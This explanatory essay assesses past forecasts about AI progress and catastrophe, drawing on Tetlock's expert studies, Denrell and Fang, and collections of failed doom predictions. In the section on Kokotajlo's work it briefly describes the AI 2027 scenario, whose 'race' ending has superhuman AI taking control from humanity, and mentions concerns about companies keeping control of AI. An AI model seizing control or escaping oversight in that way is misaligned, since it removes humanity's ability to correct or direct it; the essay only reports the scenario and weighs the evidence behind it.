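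Some forecasts were far too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted on a forecasting panel that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the same date, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it was already $100 billion that July.

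Almost everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI to solve an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, who had expected AI to make a mess of the 2024 elections, was one of the few to foresee this progress, though the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

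Todd thinks he made two mistakes. He guessed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would settle somewhere between the old pace and the new one. He also misread the shape of the curve, because low scores can hide steady progress. A rise from 2% to 4% is the same size on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both double the score.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and his conclusion supports the view he argued in March 2025, that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But he also judged his own forecasts too slow, and errors this large don't depend on fine judgments about scoring. He also found that most forecasters had been right to expect little effect on economic output or employment by now.

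### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that told a story for each year up to 2026, with each year following from the one before. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with him for the magazine Asterisk and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

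Kokotajlo expected excitement about AI to build through 2023, with training costs above $100 million. He also predicted that the United States and China would fight over computer chips in 2024, but that fight began in 2022. For 2025 he wrote, "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore." He expected developers to instead let models work longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" where several copies divide a task and check each other's work. This is close to how AI agents now operate. AI assistants became common in 2026, as he expected.

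His biggest mistake was about politics. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda and censorship, which would lead American liberals and conservatives to use separate sets of websites and software by 2026. "I think I basically missed this," he told Collier. He was also wrong about when the chip shortage would ease and how developers would train agents. He expected them to use games such as Diplomacy, but they used maths, programming and web research problems.

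The essay doesn't belong in the tally, because Kokotajlo became well known only later, but it is good evidence that he understood where the technology was heading. Numerical forecasts would be stronger evidence, because a long story makes so many claims that a reader can easily remember only the correct ones, and he admits that some of his predictions weren't quantitative enough to judge. When Collier asked how much the essay should raise her confidence in his later work, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

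The later work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. In the original "race" ending, superhuman AI takes control from humanity. The team then wrote a "slowdown" ending in which things turn out better.

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that they had considered 2027 the most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think superhuman AI will probably arrive after 2028.

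In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that, on numerical measures, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would become about 32, and the events it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, which has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's count, Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion a year.

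The team has changed its dates several times since the scenario came out. The milestones in the table differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI | 2027 the most likely year, with later medians |
| February 2026 | AI fully automates coding | Kokotajlo's median was 2029, Lifland's the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
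| August 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The April change comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines that were only slightly shorter. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shortened them sharply and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

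Their main reason was a report by METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on an internal index of benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI helping with the research. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, that would mean AI had raised the pace to around 1.7 times its old level. In August, even in Kokotajlo's model, the team's most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

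So even these forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of progress, though the evidence is less solid than the size of the revision suggests. The 1.9 figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR described the 80% figure as a guess, and the public version of its report leaves out the evidence that growth in computing power couldn't explain the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, most of which pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028, but some of these also relied on Anthropic's data, so they aren't fully independent checks.

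Changing a forecast isn't a fault in itself. Then-Prince Charles set a new deadline after the old one had passed, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved theirs both earlier and later before the original date arrived, and explained each change. Still, a median forecast that can move by a year or more within a few months is a rough guide at best, and it will probably move again.

### Dates that came too early

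Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted when AI will surpass people, and the predictions whose dates have passed were all wrong. In 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, according to AGIRecord, a collection of such predictions. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", as Fortune (2024) reported, and smarter than all humans together within five years. A month later, when asked how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year". In late 2025 Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reported that he thought his own company might achieve it as early as 2026.

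Other well-known people's forecasts have also been too fast. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent AI predictions, had settled five of its twelve cases, with one hit and four misses. The hit was the Olympiad gold medal. The misses were Musk's date of 2025, Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

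Two of these verdicts need qualifying. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, so Amodei's forecast came true late, at least inside his own company. The verdict on Altman seems harsh, since Anthropic's coding agent already had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025, as Lifland and Kokotajlo note.

Some of the difference between these failures and Todd's results comes from what people were predicting. Benchmarks consist of well-defined problems whose answers a computer can often check, and AI has improved fastest at problems of that kind. AGI requires a system to handle nearly everything people do, including long and messy jobs, so one persistent weakness can delay it for years.

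Musk's record is a good reason to ignore his next date, but the failed AGI dates don't show that forecasters in general expect AGI too soon. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, every date that has passed must have been too early, just as every expired prediction of the end of the world must have failed. Forecasts of 2040 or 2060 might turn out to be much too slow, but nobody can mark them wrong until AGI exists or those years arrive.

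| Forecast | Event and deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Failed |
| Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans by 2025 | Failed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Failed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than all humans together by 2029 | Still open |
| Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Disputed |
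| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Late, at least at Anthropic |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Superhuman AI, with 2027 the most likely year | Still open |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 | Still open |

### From fast progress to disaster

The chance of an AI catastrophe is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause one, multiplied by the chance that catastrophe follows if it does. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that AI will surpass all human experts by 2035. One thinks the chance of catastrophe would then be 50%, and the other thinks it would be 1%, so their overall estimates are 10% and 0.2%. If rapid progress persuades both of them to raise the 20% to 80%, their estimates become 40% and 0.8%. Both should be four times as worried as before, but their estimates still differ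 by a factor of fifty.

When the organisers asked the tournament's superforecasters to assume that AGI or some other transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. AI experts had given 3% without that assumption. The superforecasters' expectation of slower progress therefore explains part of the gap between the two groups, but probably not all of it.

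Faster progress might also make disaster more likely once powerful AI exists, because people would have less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to ensure by 2027 that an AI replacing their researchers is safe, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Their argument is reasonable, but benchmark scores can't confirm it. A higher score on FrontierMath is evidence that an AI system can solve harder problems, but it barely helps predict whether a company could keep control of it.

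Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is one of the few cases where the same person forecast both the technology and its harmful effects long enough ago to check. He was mostly right about what AI could do by 2026. He still thinks the kind of manipulation he feared was technically possible, but as far as anyone can tell, it didn't split the country's internet in two.

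## Are famous forecasters less accurate than others?

Paul Ehrlich and Elon Musk kept large audiences after their predictions failed, but a few notorious cases can't show that famous forecasters are less accurate than others, because hardly anyone records the failed predictions of obscure people. A fair test would ask well-known and little-known forecasters the same questions and score every answer.

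### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to running that test. Starting in the 1980s, he recruited 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved some forecasting. They took part anonymously, and about two-thirds had doctorates. They made some 28,000 predictions over almost 20 years (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*).

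Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible answers. For example, a government might be weaker, stronger or about as strong after its next election. The expert divided ten points among the three answers to show how likely each was. The Journal of Accountancy gives a total of 82,361 probabilities, roughly three for each prediction.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on "discrimination", the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster who always gives the base rate can be perfectly calibrated and still discriminate badly.

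The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every answer a one-in-three chance. Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than the experts. But predicting that the recent past would continue worked slightly better than relying on the experts, and formal statistical models did much better. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Experts also did no better in their own fields than outside them.

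The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that the study made experts look worse than they are by leaving out questions they would have thought too easy. That is a fair point about expertise in general, but it matters less for catastrophe predictions, since people seldom argue about a disaster when the answer is easy.

The experts' style of thinking made more difference to their accuracy than their qualifications or politics. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, after an ancient Greek saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply a single theory to many subjects and often call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes combine conflicting evidence from many sources and say "maybe" more often. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, who did especially badly on long-range forecasts.

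Foxes also changed their minds more after a surprise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, gives how much a person's confidence should change. If an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and then something happens that was three times as likely under a rival theory, the expert's confidence should fall to 57%. Tetlock's foxes moved about 59% as far as they should have, which in this example would leave them 67% sure. Hedgehogs moved 19% as far as they should have, so they would still be 76% sure.

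Many experts defended their failed predictions by saying they had nearly been right, or had made "the right mistake" because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for these defences, and the hedgehogs still did worse.

*Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) reports that pessimists did no worse than optimists. Both groups included hedgehogs, among them environmental "doomsters" who believed the world was close to apocalypse and "boomsters" who believed the opposite. So the study gives no reason to discount a warning just because it is gloomy, but it does give a reason to discount a speaker who admits no doubt.

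### What the study found about fame

Popular accounts often say that Tetlock found famous experts to be less accurate. According to an article from Marquette University Law School, fame was "the only consistent predictor" of accuracy, and greater fame predicted lower accuracy. Gardner also wrote in *Clear confident and wrong* that the more famous an expert is, the less accurate he is.

Tetlock's own claim is narrower. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), as quoted in The New Atlantis, he wrote that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight." He also reports that people who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). The second correlation is modest, since differences in this habit are associated with only about 8% of the variation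 in prominence, so many experts don't fit the pattern.

An overconfident forecaster can be more accurate than a well-calibrated one. Suppose an expert always says 95% and is right 80% of the time, while a colleague always says 55% and is right 55% of the time. The expert is badly overconfident and the colleague is perfectly calibrated, but the expert has the better average Brier score, 0.18 against 0.25, because the expert knows more.

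The popular claim that famous forecasters are less accurate still has some support, since overconfidence worsens a forecaster's score, other things being equal. In *The problem with punditry*, published in The Jerusalem Post, Tetlock wrote that sceptics who suspect fame goes with lower accuracy are "closer to the truth" than people who trust the media to weed out bad forecasters.

### How a correct warning can be a bad sign

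Some forecasters become famous because they called one extreme event, as Roubini did. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success can be evidence of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so most signs that seem to point to one are false alarms. A forecaster who allows for this will seldom predict a crash, so when one comes, many of the people who predicted it will be those who overreact to weak signs and predict crashes often.

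Suppose there is a 5% chance of a crash each year, and 100 forecasters, of whom 80 are careful and 20 are bold.

| | Careful forecasters (80) | Bold forecasters (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of predicting a crash before a crash year | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of predicting a crash before a quiet year | 1% | 40% |
| Expected number who predict the crash when it comes | 4 | 10 |
| Share of all years in which each is right | 94% | 60% |

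After the crash, 14 people can say they predicted it. Ten of them are bold forecasters, although bold forecasters make up only a fifth of the whole group. Anyone who picks an adviser from the 14 will probably get someone who is wrong in four years out of ten.

The share of years a forecaster gets right is a flawed measure, though. Someone who never predicts a crash would be right 95% of the time, better than everyone in the table, but would be useless as a source of warnings. A better measure is how many times more often a forecaster warns before a crash than before a quiet year. This ratio is 5 for the careful forecasters and only 1.25 for the bold ones. The bold forecasters catch half of all crashes, but they warn so often that their warnings contain little information.

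Denrell and Fang tested the idea on seven consecutive rounds of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, which covered about 50 forecasters every six months. Fang told the podcast Freakonomics that economists who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

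Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, an economist who correctly predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to stay low. Sohn said the idea came from a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A post on the finance blog Daily Speculations criticises the study for using only three years of data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. It adds that the main result, a correlation of 0.53 between correct extreme calls and average error, is partly a matter of arithmetic. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and anyone who makes many such forecasts will correctly predict more extreme outcomes but also make larger errors. The arithmetic is right, but it is also most of Denrell and Fang's explanation.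 The short period is the more serious problem, because it is hard to tell a bad forecaster from an unlucky one with only seven surveys.

Denrell's data don't fully support his claim that even two successful bold predictions are probably a fluke. Whether they are depends on what the forecaster knew. If one person in the example had reliable private information about banks, correctly predicting a crash would be good evidence of skill. An outsider can partly check whether a forecaster has such information by counting that person's false alarms.

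Tetlock's hedgehogs show a similar pattern over a longer period. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the experts who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, even though foxes are more accurate on average. Some hedgehogs foresaw the civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Others predicted a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing nations.

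Few people keep count of failed predictions. The economist Steven Levitt said on Freakonomics that his mother predicted a stock market crash every year and had been right twice in 15 years. She talked a lot about those two, and he had to remind her of the other 13.

### Why detailed stories persuade

Most listeners hear a warning long before they can check it, so its effect depends partly on how it sounds. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work.

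One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average answer of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The two averages can't both be right, because whenever both events happen, the suspension happens too.

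Forecasters also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a separate test, students thought an earthquake in California that caused a deadly flood was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred than how likely both are to happen. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely, and that higher probability raises people's estimate for the whole story. Each extra detail can only lower the story's probability, even though it makes the story more coherent.

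No individual forecaster in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each group saw only one version of the question. The mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a danger that the first had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. Either way, the forecasters' estimates depended on whether the question described how the event might come about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is prominent for warning that AI could cause human extinction, applied the result to futurists in the essay *Burdensome Details*. He worried that they would write long, plausible histories of the future and that readers would accept every detail because a few central claims sounded strong. The same caution applies to scenarios of AI catastrophe, because a reader can find a month-by-month account convincing without noticing how many separate things have to happen for it to come true.

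However, Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people underrate outcomes that can come about in many ways, each unlikely, such as the failure of a careful plan. A listener may therefore give too much weight to one vivid route to an AI disaster and too little to all the others combined.

Detailed scenarios can mislead foxes too. In one of Tetlock's exercises, experts judged whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers correctly added up to 100%. Tetlock then split the question into scenarios involving elections, a referendum and the economy, and the probabilities added up to 158% on average and 209% among the foxes. Foxes are good at seeing how different things might happen, so they found many of the scenarios believable. When they scaled their numbers back to 100%, their forecasts were only as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

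### Rewards for bold forecasts

A forecaster may also have good reasons to say something bolder than they believe. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, built a model in which every forecaster has the same information but employers reward both accuracy and publicity. In an earlier version of the paper, Laster and colleagues write the expected pay for forecasting a value *x* as

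*w* − *s*(*μ* − *x*)² + *bP* × *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*)

Here *w* is base pay and *μ* is the average expected outcome. The second term is a penalty for straying from that best estimate, and *s* sets its size. The last term is the expected bonus for publicity. *P* is the value of the publicity that goes to whoever is right, *b* sets how much of it the forecaster receives, *f*(*x*) is the probability that *x* happens, and *n*(*x*) is the number of forecasters who share the credit if it does.

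Everyone forecasts *μ* if employers care only about accuracy, but forecasters spread out in proportion to the true probabilities if employers care only about publicity. Suppose 100 forecasters all know that the chance of a recession is 10%. If they all predict growth, anyone who switches will get all the credit if a recession comes. Forecasters keep switching until ten predict a recession, at which point nobody gains by changing. Ten experts then seem to expect a recession, although all 100 think it unlikely.

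To test the model, Laster and colleagues examined 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 firms made between 1976 and 1995. Forecasts by industrial corporations, which use them mainly for their own planning, differed from the average forecast by 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.82 points for independent consultants, who need publicity to attract clients. The independent consultants also made the largest errors.

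The average of all the forecasts beat 37 of the 38 firms with long records. Four firms did better than the average between 1977 and 1986, but none of them did between 1987 and 1995.

These data fit the model but don't prove it. Laster and colleagues did not know how each firm paid its forecasters, and the type of firm accounted for only about 10% of the variation in boldness. Independent consultants may just be people who trust their own opinions. If the model is right, though, some of the extreme forecasts in Denrell and Fang's study may have been bids for attention rather than bad judgment, because the *Wall Street Journal* gave the most accurate economist in its survey an article of their own.

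In the model, a bold forecaster has to be right occasionally to earn the bonus. A warning of human extinction can't earn it, because nobody would be left to give credit if the warning came true. Laster and colleagues mention an alternative that fits such warnings better, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after a desktop file of contacts. Under this hypothesis, journalists who need an extreme view call the person known for it, whether or not that person has ever been right. Tetlock gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of a producer choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who thinks little will change. He expects the producer to pick the first. The hypothesis also fits the online visibility of climate predictions that left out any uncertainty.

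Incentives can also discourage people from making alarming predictions. Levitt pointed out that pension fund managers prefer to stay with the crowd, because nobody blames them for a mistake that everyone made. A scientist or official with a reputation to protect may likewise understate a danger. Incentives are therefore a reason to doubt that public statements match private beliefs, but the statements may be either more or less alarming than the beliefs.

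### Commentators and people who build AI

Newer research supports parts of this picture but offers little evidence about fame. A tournament for American intelligence agencies began in 2011, and Tetlock's team entered it with volunteers. The best volunteers were more open-minded thinkers, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The Forecasting Collaborative asked teams of social scientists to predict monthly changes in matters such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. The teams did no better on average than simple benchmarks.

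Economists are overconfident too. Gaskell reports on a study of 16,559 survey forecasts in which economists were 53% sure on average and right less than a quarter of the time. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed analyzed the same survey and found that economists are fairly accurate about the near term but too sure of themselves a year or two ahead, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). Most AI warnings concern events further away than that. None of these studies compares famous forecasters with obscure ones, so the evidence on fame still comes mainly from Tetlock.

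Even his result doesn't show that fame makes people less accurate. He thought confident experts both attract media attention and seek it. If that is the whole explanation, going on television doesn't make a careful scientist less reliable, and a listener who already knows how someone reasons learns little more from their fame.

Tetlock's experts also mostly commented on events that other people controlled, whereas the head of an AI company sees unreleased models and helps decide how quickly the next one arrives. Access to classified information did not distinguish Tetlock's better forecasters from the worse ones, but inside information can help when it concerns the event itself, as American intelligence did before the invasion of Ukraine. Company leaders predicted slightly faster AI progress than occurred, but their forecasts were closer than those of superforecasters, so fame was not a sign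 of lower accuracy in this case. Their inside knowledge is less useful for predicting whether powerful AI would cause a catastrophe, because no company has seen that happen.

Geoffrey Hinton became famous for research on neural networks, not for a lucky forecast or a talent for television, so Tetlock's finding about experts in demand and Denrell and Fang's argument give little reason to doubt his forecasts. But distinguished scientists can also forecast badly, as Ehrlich did. Hinton was sure that AI would soon replace radiologists, which it didn't, but he gave extinction a 10% to 20% chance. Tetlock's results are a better reason to distrust his confident forecast about radiologists than his estimate of the chance of extinction.

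## What share came true, and can the lists of failures be trusted?

Tetlock could score his experts fairly because he collected their predictions before anyone knew the answers. Critics, admirers and journalists mostly gathered public warnings of war, famine and collapse afterwards, so the share that came true in their lists depends partly on which ones they chose to include.

### The tally

The table counts predictions that have an outcome label, including the one behind the Rees–Pinker bet. It leaves out warnings that are still open or have no label, and the predictions that made three forecasters famous for being right (Todd, Turchin, and Roubini in 2006). It also leaves out statements that didn't predict a disaster, such as the bets on metals, oil and temperature and the forecasts of AI progress. Ehrlich's famine prediction counts once, although later editions of his book changed its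 date. Rode and Fischbeck's 48 climate predictions are a separate collection with its own rules.

| Predictions | Came true | Partly true | Late | Disputed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| *By domain* | | | | | |
| War and nuclear attack (11) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Famine and environment (5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Crashes and collapsing states (7) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
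| Other technology and epidemics (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI (4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *By horizon* | | | | | |
| Up to 3 years (11) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 to 10 years (8) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| More than 10 years (8) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tied to the next war, no date (2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *By speaker* | | | | | |
| Officials, officers and politicians (6) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Scholars and scientists (14) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
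| Business and technology people (6) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Novelists (3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the 29 predictions, or 7%, came true outright. These were the American warning about Ukraine and C. P. Snow's remark that millions in poor countries would "perhaps" starve within ten years. Counting predictions that came true partly or late raises the share to 28%. Adding back the three forecasters who became famous afterwards would bring the outright successes to 5 out of 32, or 16%. The outright rate is unreliable because those three cases would more than double it.

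Another five forecasts included explicit probabilities, from Tegmark's one in six to Yardeni's 70%. None of the five events happened. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 from assigning every event a 50% chance.

Predictions with nearer deadlines did slightly better. None of the eight with deadlines more than ten years away came true in time, even in part, though the one behind the Rees–Pinker bet is disputed. Scholars and scientists made all eight, so we can't tell from the table whether the long horizon or the kind of speaker explains their poor record. Officials look more accurate than scholars mainly because of Baldwin and the air-raid planners, who described what the next war would be like without having to say when it would start.

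These 29 predictions are here because somebody wrote about them, often because they failed, so they are not a random sample. Suppose prominent people make 1,000 dated warnings and 200 come true. If writers write about 10% of the successes and 30% of the failures, the record will contain 20 successes and 240 failures, and the success rate will look like 8% instead of 20%. If they write about 30% of the successes and 10% of the failures, it will look like 43%. Nobody knows what share of the real successes or failures gets written about.

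### How a search for failures finds only failures

In 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published a collection of press clippings called *Wrong Again*. *Wrong Again* reports that none of the apocalyptic predictions due by then had come true. The institute describes the predictions as "notably wild predictions from notable people in government and science". It credits Tony Heller, who runs a website critical of mainstream climate science, with collecting many of the clippings first.

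Anyone who collects wild predictions to show that they failed will end up with a list of failures. A correct prediction stops looking wild once it comes true, and the collector has no reason to include it. The list would therefore contain no successes whether one in a hundred such predictions came true or one in three.

Many of the entries are real failures, including several dates for an ice-free Arctic. But about a third of the headings give no deadline, and one gives 2070 as the date of a new ice age. The 1974 warning about ozone appears because no "great peril to life" followed, even though a treaty later banned the chemicals responsible. Other entries are deadlines for action, such as a British prime minister's 2009 statement that the world had 50 days to save the planet from catastrophe.

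In at least one case, the institute's heading changes the prediction. The heading "Rising seas to 'obliterate' nations by 2000" is based on a 1989 Associated Press interview with Noel Brown, a United Nations environment official. Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) checked the article and found that Brown had said rising seas could wipe out entire nations if the warming trend was not reversed by 2000. He gave no date for the flooding, and the studies behind the article looked as far ahead as 2100. Even so, his warning was more alarming than those studies, which did not say that nations had only ten years to save themselves.

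Another entry is a prediction attributed to the climate scientist James Hansen that Manhattan's West Side Highway would be underwater by 2019. It comes from a 1988 conversation with the writer Bob Reiss. According to Skeptical Science's *Examining Hansen's prediction about the West Side Highway*, Reiss had asked what the view from Hansen's office might look like in 40 years if carbon dioxide doubled. Reiss later told a reporter that he had asked about 20 years, but he has since said he misremembered. The 40-year version would move the date to 2028 and add a condition that almost certainly won't be met by then. But the condition is known only from accounts both men gave years later. A strict scorer would leave the remark out because nobody published it at the time.

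Myron Ebell, who directed the institute's energy and environment centre, wrote about the list in the Washington Examiner's *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century* (2019). After 50 years of mistaken predictions, he asked, "is there any reason to believe" the current ones? We can't tell from the list, because it would look the same if many other warnings had come true. It does show that respected scientists and officials can be badly wrong, and that newspapers will print their predictions.

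A different rule for choosing predictions gives a different result. Hugo (2022), in *Many climate predictions do come true*, checked the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk's claim that "not a single one" of environmentalists' climate predictions had come true. She started from published scientific projections, including the 17 that Hausfather and colleagues assessed, and rated the claim false. She also counted the IPCC's 1990 forecast as fairly accurate, which is a little generous, because the forecast implied about 0.55°C of warming by 2012 and the world warmed by about 0.39°C. Her sample is also biased, since it consists mostly of temperature projections rather than predictions of disaster.

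### What a fair dataset would need

Some people who worry about AI have complained that nobody has built a neutral dataset of past warnings about technology. Both sides therefore rely on examples they happen to remember. The most important part of such a dataset would be the rule for finding cases. A researcher could pick newspaper issues at random from each decade and record every warning in them before looking up what happened.

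For each warning, the researcher would need to record more than the outcome:

- **Whether the warners were building the technology.** The heads of AI companies say their own product could be catastrophic, whereas Ehrlich was warning about other people's families and farms. Builders know more, but they may also gain from making their product sound powerful.
- **Whether the argument survived informed criticism at the time.** Armstrong found the flaw in Batra's cycles two years before the predicted depression. The person judging this should see only documents from the period, because hindsight makes every failed argument look weak.
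- **What people did in response.** Without this, a warning that led people to prevent the harm looks the same as a false alarm.
- **The deadline, scale and confidence in the original words.** Brown's interview shows how easily a later summary can change them.

The present tally is nearly useless on the first point because it includes only two labelled warnings from people who had worked at companies building the technology they feared. These are Amodei's and Brundage's, and both are disputed.

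### The argument about coffee

Critics of AI warnings often cite old fears that now seem silly. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. In his Palladium essay on failed predictions of doom, Ben Landau-Taylor tries to explain why such fears keep appearing. He finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse before the First World War. Nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took almost no notice. Since 1918, he says, the public has feared one apocalypse after another.

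He describes a regular sequence. First, intellectuals show, usually correctly, that an extreme version of a technology would destroy civilisation. Some of them then argue, on weaker assumptions, that this could happen within a decade or two. Journalists, activists and novelists drop the remaining caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, often without anyone having refuted the original argument. In 1950, for example, the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a "cobalt bomb" whose fallout would stay lethal for years. Many people came to fear that a war would irradiate the whole Earth, but nobody built the bomb, and the fear faded over the next decade or two.

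Landau-Taylor thinks these arguments fail at the step from "possible" to "soon". That step is worth checking, and Ehrlich and Snow both made their mistakes there. With AI, however, people can partly check it as the technology develops, and most forecasts for 2026 underestimated AI progress. A public appetite for apocalypse doesn't show that a given warning is false, since the same audience would spread a true one just as eagerly. Landau-Taylor partly accepts this, writing that technology does become more destructive over time and that each prediction deserves to be judged on its technical merits.

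Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticized the comparison with coffee. He argued that one failed warning shows only that warnings sometimes fail, which everybody knew. To use failed warnings as a general reason for calm, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than real dangers that people ignored. His examples of ignored dangers include tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and al-Qaeda. He thinks such a count is somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

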